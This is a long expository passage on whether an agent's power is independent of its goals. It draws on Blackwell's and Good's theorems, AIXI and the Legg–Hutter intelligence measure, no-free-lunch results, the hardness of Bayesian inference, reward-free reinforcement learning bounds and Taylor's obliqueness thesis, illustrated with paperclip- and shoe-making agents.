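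A test that is right only 60% of the time is useless to the paperclip maker, because even when it indicates steel, the line is worth only 6, the same as the safe option. It cannot be better than the 80% test for any other agent either, because an agent with the 80% test can imitate it by rolling a die after each test and reversing the result on a 1 or a 2. The results are then right 60% of the time, so whatever an agent could achieve with the 60% test, it could also achieve with the 80% test and a die.

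Statisticians call the imitation a garbling of the original. By Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is at least as good as another for every goal only if the second is a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved this for two hypotheses in 1951 and extended it two years later. He also showed that the ranking still holds when both experiments are repeated, so ten independent readings of the 80% test are at least as good for every goal as ten of the 60% test.

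QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the theorem in terms of posteriors. The 80% test moves the probability of steel from 50% to either 80% or 20%, and the 60% test moves it only to 60% or 40%. Garbling can only pull posteriors back towards the prior.

Many pairs of experiments don't fit this pattern. Suppose the agents can test the warehouse with a magnet or by smell. The magnet always sticks if the contents are steel, but it sticks half the time if they are leather, because some leather goods have steel buckles. If it doesn't stick, the warehouse must hold leather. A warehouse full of leather always smells of it, but one full of steel smells of leather half the time, because of what it held before. If there is no smell, the warehouse must hold steel. The table gives each agent's expected utility if it can use one test before acting.

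| Test | Paperclip maker | Shoe maker | Idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 60% accurate | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 80% accurate | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Magnet | 6.5 | 7 | 10 |
| Smell | 7 | 6.5 | 10 |

The paperclip maker does better with the smell test, which can prove that the warehouse holds steel, and the shoe maker does better with the magnet. Neither test is a garbling of the other, because randomly reversing doubtful results can't make them certain. Which test is better depends on the goal.

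A test that removes more bits of uncertainty can still be worth less for a particular goal. On average, the magnet removes 0.31 bits of uncertainty about the contents and the 80% test removes 0.28, but the 80% test is worth more to the paperclip maker. According to QuantEcon, a test is better for every goal only if it reduces uncertainty at least as much by every measure in a very large family, which includes bits.

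One could rank more pairs of tests by considering fewer kinds of decision. Chen (2025), in *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*, proposes two rankings that cover more cases than Blackwell's, and applies them to decisions with only two actions. No such ranking could place the magnet above the smell test or below it, because each maker has only two actions, running its line or taking the safe option, and they still disagree about which test is better.

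If the paperclip maker and the shoe maker had time for both tests, each could run them and get 7, assuming that the buckles have nothing to do with the lingering smell. With time for only one, they would collect different evidence and could end up with different beliefs about the same warehouse, even though both had applied Bayes' theorem perfectly. The way Bayesian inference updates beliefs on given evidence doesn't depend on the agent's goal, but the goal can determine which evidence the agent should look for.

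### When knowing more does harm

Good's theorem assumes that gathering the evidence doesn't itself reduce the agent's expected utility. The 80% test adds 1 to each maker's expected utility, so neither should run it if doing so would lose more than 1. The idle agent gains nothing from the test, so it should accept no loss to run it. The size of the loss may also depend on the goal. If the test destroys some of any steel it finds, the paperclip maker loses material it needs, while the shoe maker loses nothing.

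The proof also assumes that looking changes only the agent's beliefs, which may not hold when others react. Suppose the safe option is a merchant's offer of 6 for the warehouse, contents unseen. The merchant withdraws the offer from anyone who has tested the contents, fearing that they would sell only if the contents were wrong. A maker that runs the test is left with only its production line, worth 5 on average, so it would have done better to skip the test and take the 6.

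If someone predicts the agent's choices, the reaction can come even before the agent looks. In an example from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person will choose without evidence about the contents, and puts a dollar in that box. An observer then offers the person a 90% reliable note about which box has the dollar. If the person refuses to read it, they can expect to get the dollar, because the psychologist has predicted that choice. If they read it, they will take the box it indicates and have only a 90% chance of getting the dollar.

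Schwarz analyses this case with causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. For the rival theory, evidential decision theory, he uses a version of Newcomb's problem. The chooser can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she expected the chooser to take it alone. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what the chooser would expect on learning that they had done it, so it recommends taking only the closed box. But anyone who looked inside the closed box first would do better to take both, whatever they saw, and the predictor knows this. Looking is therefore a sign that the closed box is empty, so the theory recommends not looking.

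Some goals concern the agent's own beliefs. Schwarz describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the novel's suspense. A free plot summary would reveal the villain and spoil the novel, so the reader would choose the biography instead and be worse off than without the summary. A commenter suggested counting a spoiled novel and an unspoiled one as different acts. The example is then not a counterexample to the theorem, since reading the summary removes one of the reader's options, but the reader still has good reason to avoid the summary.

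Schwarz also explains why the proof fails here. It assumes that the reader learns only that, say, the butler did it, which alone wouldn't make the novel less enjoyable. But the reader also learns that they now know this, which ruins the suspense. The proof works if the agent has no preferences about its own knowledge, as with a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Such a machine still has to account for the resources it uses to gather information and for rivals. How much these matter depends on its goal, because others may welcome a well-informed shoe maker but obstruct a well-informed paperclip maximiser.

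### The Legg–Hutter measure

Good's theorem takes the agent's hypotheses and priors as given. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, has a general rule for choosing them, so it is the purest example of an intelligence based on Bayesian inference. Shane Legg and Hutter built a measure of intelligence on AIXI.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for this is:

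Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, described by how it acts after each possible history, and μ is an environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Rewards are numbers that the environment sends to the agent, and their total can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. One environment with a 10-bit description counts as much as 1,024 environments with 20-bit descriptions.

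By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, repeats that action nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. The simple program scores higher because it can exploit easy patterns in many environments. If the task is to win a game of chess, Deep Blue scores higher on the bits measure.

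The formula has no separate term for a goal. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent, but this would have limited each agent to one. Explaining a goal in words would work only for an agent that understood language. They therefore made the goal part of the environment, as the rule that determines when reward arrives. Dog training works in much the same way, since a dog always wants treats and the trainer decides which trick will earn one. If one warehouse owner pays for paperclips and another pays for shoes, the two warehouses count as different environments even if they are otherwise identical. An agent needs to do well in both to get a high score.

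The measure therefore tests whether an agent with one final goal, reward, can carry out many different tasks. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that it is defined only for agents whose utility is the reward they receive. Without this restriction, an agent could get a high score just because its utility function used large numbers. But the restriction also means the measure can't properly assess an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake. Such an agent might be brilliant at making them and still receive little reward in an environment that rewards something else.

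Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They also note that a perfect agent with complete control over its reward would give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

### AIXI and simple rewards

AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−K(μ)). After a history h of actions and perceptions, it updates the weights by Bayes' theorem:

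weight of μ after h ∝ 2^(−K(μ)) × P(h | μ)

P(h | μ) is the probability that the environment would have produced those perceptions in response to those actions. AIXI then chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward, using a weighted average over all the environments. The full formula in *Quantum AIXI* (2025) also has the sum of rewards and the weights as separate factors. But AIXI perceives each reward too, so the reward counts as evidence about the environment. AIXI learns whether its owner rewards it for paperclips or shoes the same way it learns what is in the warehouse.

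An environment includes its rule for giving rewards, so the preference for simple environments is also a preference for simple reward rules. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) state in *From AGI to ASI* that simpler reward functions are exponentially more likely under AIXI's prior. Suppose that, in otherwise identical worlds, a rule that rewards human satisfaction takes 50 bits more to describe than one that rewards paperclips. The longer rule then has a prior weight 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times smaller. An agent could fail completely under the longer rule and lose almost nothing from its Legg–Hutter score. For AIXI, the difference is only a starting point, because fifty observations, each twice as likely under the longer rule as under the shorter one, would make the two weights equal.

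Evidence can't correct the prior's preference between two rules while both give the same rewards. Suppose one owner pays for paperclips indefinitely, while another pays for paperclips for 1,000 days and for shoes from then on. Until the change, AIXI will favour the first rule because it is shorter, and it may turn all its leather into packaging for paperclips. If the second owner is the real one, AIXI will be badly prepared to make shoes on day 1,001. It will soon learn the new rule, but it won't have served both owners equally well.

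Legg and Hutter need some such preference. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no method beats any other on an even average over all possible problems, and critics have used them to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply because their measure weights problems unevenly. So AIXI can outscore other agents only because the measure gives some combinations of world and goal more weight than others.

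The weights are also very uneven. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that take 100 or fewer. Description length also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, one can choose this machine so that any agent's score depends almost wholly on its performance in a single environment, such as one that rewards making paperclips. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they admit that they have no elegant solution. The prior can also affect AIXI's behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad choice of prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

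Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, take the goal back out of the environment. Their version of AIXI has the same kind of simplicity-weighted mixture of hypotheses, which they call ξ, but it maximises the expected value of a utility function u:

π* = argmax_π E[ u(history) ], with probabilities from ξ and π

Replacing u doesn't change ξ, just as swapping the two utilities in the penicillin system didn't change its table of probabilities. The agent doesn't have to infer its goal from rewards, so a complicated goal no longer starts at a disadvantage.

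Even this agent can't have every goal. Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at time t, and nothing if it never does. Pressing at time 10 gets 0.9 and pressing at time 100 gets 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but waiting for ever gets nothing. The agent's goals, like AIXI-tl's, must also be about its own history, not directly about paperclips in the outside world.

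Two such agents, one built to make paperclips and the other to make shoes, could start with the same beliefs but might not keep them. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI explores only when it expects the knowledge to be useful, and the same holds when a utility function replaces the reward. Outside the warehouse, with time for one test, the paperclip maker would check for a smell and the shoe maker would use the magnet.

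## Where the goal re-enters: priors, search and limited computation

An agent needs a prior, a method for choosing plans and time for the calculations, none of which Bayes' theorem supplies. Each of these can serve some goals better than others.

### Priors that evidence never corrects

AIXI gives every computable environment some weight, so enough evidence could overturn any initial preference among them. But the evidence it encounters depends on its actions, and Leike and Hutter (2015) use this dependence in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to construct priors that ruin its performance.

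Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI stick to almost any policy that a computer could follow. Suppose the policy is to make shoes every day. The prior gives most of its weight, 1/(1 + ε), to a world that behaves normally while the agent makes shoes but gives no further reward once the agent does anything else. The remaining ε/(1 + ε) goes to the usual mixture of hypotheses. The prior's designer chooses ε, which is small. While the agent makes shoes, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so Bayes' theorem never changes their relative weights.

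If ε is 0.01, the weights are about 99% and 1%. Rewards in this framework lie between 0 and 1, so AIXI expects at most 0.0099 from doing anything except making shoes. It keeps making shoes as long as it expects more than 0.01 from them, even if paperclips would actually earn 0.9. Making one paperclip could show that the threat was empty, but AIXI never makes one. The dogmatic prior adds only about seven bits to the description of each ordinary hypothesis. Seven observations, each twice as likely under the usual mixture as under the threatening world, would offset this, but AIXI never sees any.

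The "indifference prior" applies to an AIXI that maximises reward over a fixed number of steps. It works as if a hidden coin toss before each step decided whether to swap the functions of two buttons. The agent predicts the same perceptions whatever it does, so all policies tie and its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which prevents AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limited time and program length, from doing anything.

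These priors also undermine the proofs that AIXI is the best possible agent. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. With a different prior in the measure itself, a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy, including AIXI's, is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is because for any policy there is an environment that gives that policy high reward and its rivals low reward.

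In the shoe example, AIXI's forecasts of its own policy's reward converge on the truth, and it is wrong only about things it never tries, so its inference is not at fault. An agent can therefore apply Bayes' theorem perfectly, start from a prior that rules nothing out, and still have very little power. A suitable dogmatic prior can also trap many other kinds of Bayesian agent. For example, it could make an agent settle for predicting one bit in three correctly when tossing a coin would get half right.

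A prior can also favour some goals over others. Suppose a paperclip maker and a shoemaker both wrongly believe that touching steel sets off an alarm that will lock them out of their warehouse for good. The shoemaker loses nothing because it only needs leather. The paperclip maker never touches the steel, so it makes no paperclips and never learns that there is no alarm. The two have the same prior and the same method of inference, but only the shoemaker can achieve its goal.

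Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the idealised computers behind these priors are unnatural, and consider allowing only computers that a short program on some standard machine could imitate. But this requires choosing the standard machine. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to find a natural choice by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable answer.

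A better reply is that bad priors do less harm where mistakes aren't permanent. If every hypothesis describes a world with a fixed set of states in which the agent can always return to an earlier state, its performance approaches the best possible as it looks further ahead. No such hypothesis includes a permanent punishment, so the prior gives the threat no probability.

Another remedy is for the agent to explore more than is optimal by the Bayesian calculation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp also explores more, and its average shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks to zero in every computable environment. However, Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very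 likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent could also bring its shortfall to zero by falling into a trap, because a terrible result would then be the best one available. The shoe maker had nothing to gain from touching the steel, and doing so would ruin it if the warehouse did have an alarm.

### Searching for the best option

Even an agent with accurate beliefs may have to search for a good plan. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search method beats any other on average over all possible objectives:

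Σ_f P(scores | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(scores | f, m, b)

Here f is an objective function, which gives each option a score, and the sums are over all such functions. The letters a and b stand for any two search methods, and m is the number of options that each has tried. The theorem has four conditions:

1. There are finitely many options and finitely many possible scores.
2. The method learns about the objective only by trying options and seeing their scores.
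3. Repeated trials of an option don't count, and performance depends only on the scores seen, not on computing time.
4. Every possible objective has equal weight.

In a variant of the eight-switch example, the machine can't read its goal from a card and can only enter a setting and see the score. If the goal ranks the 256 settings at random, the scores so far give no information about which untried setting is best. The best setting is therefore equally likely to come at any point in the search, and a machine that never repeats a setting needs 128.5 trials on average to reach it. Averaged over all possible objectives, a method that moves towards higher scores finds the highest score no sooner than one that moves towards lower scores.

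When several settings tie for best, the search is shorter. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of trials needed to find a best option as (N + 1)/(n + 1), where N is the number of options and n is the number of best ones. With 256 settings, a yes-or-no goal takes about two trials if half of the settings satisfy it and 128.5 if only one does.

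Suppose the score is the number of switches that are on. The machine can enter any setting and then flip the switches one at a time, keeping each flip that raises the score. This takes nine trials. The same method works for any goal that scores a setting by how many switches match a secret pattern. There are 256 such goals, and each takes nine trials, so the machine is value-independent within this group. It is also far better than blind search. But if only the exact pattern scores a point, flipping one switch at a time doesn't help, and the average number of trials goes back to 128.5.

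No machine can do as well as this on every goal. Any machine needs 128.5 trials on average across all rankings of the settings, so one that does equally well on every ranking needs an average of 128.5 trials for each. A machine that tries settings in a random order does exactly as well. So when goals can be discovered only by trial, a machine that is value-independent over all of them is no better than blind search.

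The theorem also implies that a method that does better than blind search on some goals must do worse on others, but the average loss may be tiny. On a matching goal, one setting scores 8, eight settings score 7, and so on. Distributing the same scores differently over the 256 settings gives about 10¹⁸⁹ different goals. Flipping one switch at a time saves about 120 trials on each of the 256 matching goals, or about 31,000 trials in total. The method must take that many extra trials over all the other goals combined, so a machine can specialise in matching goals and still do almost exactly as well as blind search, on average, on the rest.

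On the panel, the world stays the same and only the goal varies, so the no-free-lunch theorem is directly relevant to value-independence, even though people often describe it as a claim about all possible worlds.

#### Do the theorem's conditions hold?

An obvious reply is that real goals aren't spread evenly over all possible objectives. A later version of the theorem shows that if the goals in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average over the set if and only if it is closed under permutation. This means that reassigning a goal's scores to different settings always produces another goal in the set. The 256 goals with a single acceptable setting form such a set, but the 256 matching goals don't, because shuffling their scores nearly always destroys the pattern.

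Very few sets of goals are closed in this way. A panel with two switches has 16 yes-or-no goals, and only 31 of the 65,535 sets that can be made from them are closed. With three switches, it's 511 out of about 10⁷⁷. Igel and Toussaint also show that a set can't be closed if its goals put even a modest limit on how much flipping one switch can change the score. Many real goals have such a limit, since bending one wire slightly rarely turns a good paperclip factory into a useless one. However, if a set isn't closed, that shows only that some method beats another by some standard, and the difference might be small.

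The theorem also assumes a finite number of options. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), similar results hold for functions of real numbers only in a few extreme cases. This limitation matters less for digital computers, because they represent numbers with a finite number of bits.

This reply shows how search can be useful, but it doesn't restore value-independence over all goals. Wolpert and Macready conclude that a method's average performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it faces. Flipping one switch at a time works because partial success raises the score. The machine's general-purpose search is good only for goals with this kind of structure.

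The stronger reply concerns the second condition. A machine that can read "all on" from a card needs only one trial, and a planner with an explicit utility function can similarly inspect its goal instead of relying only on trials. Wolpert and Macready exclude a technique called branch and bound for this reason, since it evaluates incomplete solutions. For example, a delivery company looking for its fastest route can reject every route whose first three stops already take longer than a complete route it has found.

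Reading a goal doesn't always reveal how to achieve it, though. Suppose a panel has 300 switches and the card lists a thousand rules of the form "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 7 is on". The machine must find a setting that satisfies them all. It has a complete description of its goal and can check any setting in an instant, but all known methods for finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the number of switches. If each rule instead fixed a single switch, the card would be just as easy to read, but the machine could find the answer immediately.

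### When exact inference takes too long

The puzzle with 300 switches belongs to a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it could be used to solve every problem in this class quickly. Most computer scientists think no NP-hard problem has a fast method.

Bayesian inference is itself NP-hard. Gregory Cooper proved this in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (1990) for calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks, which programmers often use to store beliefs about many uncertain facts. Such a network records how the probability of each fact depends on a few others. One can see why the calculation is hard by turning the switch puzzle into a network. A coin toss decides the position of each switch, each rule has a fact that is true if the switches satisfy it, and a final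 fact is true if all the rules hold. The probability of the final fact is above zero only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could calculate this probability quickly could quickly tell whether the puzzle has one.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard* (1993) that approximate answers can be just as hard to compute. Suppose a machine could always estimate the probability that switch 1 is on, given that all the rules hold, to within an error of less than 0.5. If every solution has the switch on, the true probability is 1, so the estimate is above 0.5. If every solution has it off, the true probability is 0, so the estimate is below 0.5. If there are solutions of both kinds, either position works. The machine could therefore set switch 1 according to the estimate, do the same for the other switches in turn,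 and solve the puzzle with 300 rough estimates.

These results apply to the worst case. Exact inference is fast if a network has no loops and each fact depends on only a few others. In other networks, approximations often work well. But an agent that has to deal with any subject can't rely on every case being easy.

These proofs don't refer to a goal, and an agent that makes paperclips faces the same difficulty as one that makes shoes. The goal matters because an agent that can't get exact answers has to accept some errors, and which errors it can tolerate depends on what it wants. Jessica Taylor also draws on this intractability to argue against separating beliefs from goals.

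Simon Lacoste-Julien, Ferenc Huszár and Zoubin Ghahramani developed the idea in *Approximate Inference for the Loss-Calibrated Bayesian* (2011). In one of their examples, the operator of a nuclear power plant is unsure of its temperature and must decide whether to shut it down. Shutting it down causes a moderate loss, but running it above a critical temperature causes a meltdown.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that a plant's temperature is near 300 degrees and a 5% chance that it is near 400, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees in each case. The plant melts down above 380 degrees. A meltdown would cost 1,000 and a shutdown costs 10. Keeping the plant running has an expected cost of 50, so the operator should shut it down. But if the operator's computer can represent the temperature only as a single bell curve, the decision depends on which curve it uses. A curve with the correct mean of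 305 degrees and the correct standard deviation of 22 gives only a 0.04% probability of a temperature above 380. The expected cost of running the plant then appears to be 0.4, and the operator keeps it running. A curve with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 49 describes the temperature less accurately, but it gives the right probability of a meltdown and leads to the right decision.

Now suppose someone else can make an even-money bet that the temperature is within 10 degrees of their guess. Using a narrow curve with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 5, they would guess 300 and take the bet, which they have a 91% chance of winning. Using the operator's wide curve, they would give this guess only a 16% chance of being right and refuse the bet. No single bell curve leads both people to the right choice, although they have the same evidence and would agree completely if they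 could calculate the exact posterior.

Lacoste-Julien and his co-authors therefore judge an approximation q by how much worse the agent does when it relies on q instead of the true posterior p:

extra loss = expected loss of the action that is best under q − expected loss of the action that is best under p

Both expectations use p, but the agent needs an approximation only when it can't calculate p. A usable method therefore has to approximate the extra loss as well.

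More computing power would reduce the conflict between the operator and the gambler. A computer that could combine two bell curves would represent the temperature exactly and serve both. An agent that has kept its data can also recalculate its approximation when its goal changes, though this takes some time. If it has kept only the approximation, it can't recover what it left out and may have to gather the evidence again.

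### What it costs to learn for any goal

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act so as to earn rewards, provides a more exact estimate of how much extra work goal-neutrality requires. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that explores an unknown environment without seeing any rewards. The environment has S states and A actions, and each attempt, or episode, lasts H steps. The agent is then given any reward function and, without exploring further, must find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible.

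Their agent first sets its own goals. For each state and each step, it learns policies using a reward given only for being in that state at that step. It then follows a random mixture of these policies, counts where each action leads, and uses the counts to model the environment. Once it is given the real reward function, the agent plans with this model. It can neglect any state that no policy could reach with more than a tiny probability, since such a state has little effect on the expected reward.

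This agent needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. Jin and colleagues also proved that any agent with the same ability needs at least about H²S²A/ε². In the setting they compare it with, learning for one known reward takes only about H²SA/ε², so being ready for any reward requires about S times as much data.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this extra factor "the price of reward generality" and explains it by saying that a later reward could depend entirely on a state the agent neglected. This shows why the agent must explore everywhere, but in the proof by Jin and colleagues the extra factor comes from the number of states an action can lead to. An agent with a single goal needs to know only how good each action's results are on average, while an agent that might be given any goal needs to know the probability of each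 result. In the proof, an action leads to one of many states with almost equal probability, and a later reward can favour any selection of those states, so slight differences in probability that cancel out under one reward can add up under another.

#### How the price depends on the number of goals

Later work has made these bounds more precise. Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that, to prepare for any reward, an agent needs at least about S²AH³/ε² episodes if the effects of its actions can change from one step to the next. The factor of S is therefore unavoidable in the worst case, and an algorithm from 2021 already matches the bound.

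But an agent can prepare for a long list of goals with much less experience. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, devised an agent that is given M reward functions in advance and must learn a good policy for each. For each goal, it keeps an optimistic and a cautious estimate of how well it can do. Before every episode it picks a goal at random to pursue, favouring goals with a large gap between the two estimates. It uses what it observes to improve a single model that serves all the goals.

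The data required grows only with the logarithm of M, partly because making an estimate much more reliable takes little extra data. To be as confident in a million estimates at once as in a single one, an agent must make each of them a million times less likely to be wrong, but the extra data this takes is proportional only to the logarithm of a million. The table gives the bounds without constants or smaller logarithmic factors, and the last column applies them to an environment with 1,000 states.

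| Goals the agent must be ready for | Episodes needed | Cost relative to one goal |
|---|---|---|
| One, known in advance | SAH³/ε² | 1 |
| A million, known in advance | SAH³ log M/ε² | about 14 |
| Any goal, revealed afterwards | S²AH³/ε² | 1,000 |

Chen and Zhang proved that the logarithm is unavoidable too. When there are enough goals, the exploration needed in the worst case is at least about SAH³/ε² times the smaller of log M and S. With 1,000 states, the list would need about 10⁴³⁴ goals before preparing for all of them took as much exploration as preparing for every possible goal.

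The agent doesn't even need to see the list of goals while it explores. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed that if the number of goals is no more than some fixed power of S, A and H, the agent can learn for all of them with about as much data as for one. However, the method also needs some extra data, and this amount is negligible only if the agent must be extremely accurate. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, ε would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵. Ridel and Cohen's method raises this threshold to about 10⁻⁴, and Chen and Zhang's needs no such extra data, but their agent must know the goals before it starts.

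The factor of S also assumes that the agent has to learn about each state separately. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) covers environments in which a list of known features describes each state and action, and both the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next are weighted sums of these features. In the worst case, the data needed grows with the square of the number of features, whether or not the agent knows its reward in advance. But this setup also limits the possible goals, because a reward can depend only on the features. An agent whose features include the amount of steel in a room but not the amount of leather can't have a goal that depends on leather.

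#### What a model can leave out

An agent that will only ever have one goal can save memory as well as data. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that many planners use to evaluate a policy π:

new value of state s = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here a is the action that π selects in s, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The function v is the planner's current estimate of each state's value, and γ discounts later rewards. Two models are value-equivalent if this calculation gives the same result with either model, for every policy and value function the planner will use.

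Suppose an action takes a robot to a room with steel half the time, an empty room 30% of the time and a room with leather 20% of the time. A paperclip maker values the steel room at 10 and the others at 0, so the action's result is worth 5 on average. It could use a simpler model with only two kinds of room, with steel and without, and still get 5. A shoe maker values the leather room at 10 and the others at 0, so for it the average is 2. It can't calculate this from the simpler model, which puts leather rooms and empty rooms in the same category.

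Such savings can be large. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a complete model of where each action leads contains 39,600 independent numbers. Getting the right averages for a single value function puts at most 400 constraints on those numbers, so many different models would work equally well for that function. Each further value function can add up to 400 more constraints. Only the true model is right for every policy and every value function. This fits Richens and colleagues' theorem, in which an agent competent at enough goals reveals an accurate model of its environment.

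Planning for even one goal usually involves many value functions, since the planner's estimates change as it works. But *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) showed that a model can support an optimal plan for a reward function if it correctly predicts every policy's long-run value, and that many different models can do this. These models may still leave out much of the environment.

When a model's size is limited, aiming for general accuracy can make it worse for the goal. Grimm and colleagues proved that the model that best predicts what will happen next may get the relevant averages wrong, even if another model of the same size would get them exactly right. In their experiments on a grid of four rooms, a simple catching game and balancing a pole on a cart, agents learned models from random actions and then planned with them. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better performance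 than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were tightly limited. Grimm and colleagues also interpret MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go without being told the rules, as applying the same principle.

So with limited data and memory, a machine that is ready for any goal will often be less powerful at a particular goal than a specialist. The disadvantage may be small if someone can list the goals in advance, but it is much larger if the machine has to be ready for every goal that is possible in principle. A specialist is at a disadvantage when its goal changes. If someone told the robot with the simpler model to make shoes, for example, it would have to explore the rooms again to find the leather.

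These extra requirements are evidence against the value-independence of a single machine, but not against strong orthogonality, which compares separate agents. A paperclip specialist and a shoe specialist each have to learn for only one goal, and the worst-case bound for one known reward is the same for both.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that some goals take more work to pursue than others, even for a specialist. A paperclip maximiser would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and resist changes to itself that made its motives more adaptive. The essay calls this extra work an "alignment tax" but doesn't estimate its size. Value equivalence suggests an effect in the opposite direction, because an agent with a simple goal can leave more out of its model. A machine in a small workshop could ignore nearly everything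 except wire, but an agent trying to turn a planet into paperclips would need to understand physics, economics and its rivals. Even then, recognising paperclips should be a small part of the work. If the tax is that small, it could determine which agents survive, but only under very close competition.

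## Whether beliefs and goals can be separated

Asking whether a machine would be as powerful with a different goal assumes that its goal could be changed without changing the rest of the machine. This is easy in the penicillin system, because the utilities and probabilities are in separate tables. Jessica Taylor doubts that agents in general can be divided this way.

Taylor calls a part of an agent orthogonal if it is basically independent of the agent's intelligence. She calls it diagonal, a term from the philosopher Nick Land, if it converges on a single point as intelligence increases. On the usual picture, goals are orthogonal and beliefs are diagonal. Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that agents tend not to separate into these two kinds of part. On her view, much of what makes up an agent changes as the agent gets better at thinking, but doesn't converge on one answer that all intelligent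 agents would share. Her arguments for this vary a good deal in strength.

### Trading belief against utility

One argument starts from what an observer can learn by watching an agent's choices:

1. Different combinations of beliefs and utilities explain the same choices equally well.
2. What counts as belief in one combination counts as utility in another.
3. Strong orthogonality is implausible for beliefs, because intelligence changes them.
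4. Therefore it is also implausible for utilities.

Suppose a farmer must plant either rice or millet. Rice is worth 6 to the farmer in a rainy season and 2 in a dry one, while millet is worth 2 in a rainy season and 8 in a dry one. A second farmer has the same fields but thinks the odds of rain are twice as high and values any rainy-season harvest half as much.

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
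|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer: probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Rice | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Millet | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Second farmer: probability | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Rice | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Millet | 1 | 8 | 3.33 |

Both farmers plant millet. The second farmer's expected utility for any crop is exactly two thirds of the first's, so the two will always agree about what to plant. The same trick works with any positive factor c(s) for each state s, because the factors cancel:

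Σ_s P(s) × U(a, s) = Σ_s [P(s) × c(s)] × [U(a, s) / c(s)]

The two farmers still make the same choices after seeing new evidence. Suppose both hear a forecast of rain that is four times as likely in a rainy season as in a dry one. The first farmer's probability of rain rises to 80%, which makes rice worth 5.2 and millet 3.2. The second farmer's rises to 89%, which makes rice worth 2.89 and millet 1.78. Both switch to rice, and the second farmer's figures are again a fixed fraction of the first's. Bayes' theorem multiplies each state's probability by a likelihood that is the same for both farmers, so the second farmer's doubled odds of rain and halved utilities for rainy harvests still cancel, whatever the farmers learn. If they become certain of rain, their beliefs agree. The second farmer still values every rainy harvest at half as much, but this no longer affects any comparison between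 crops.

### Savage's convention

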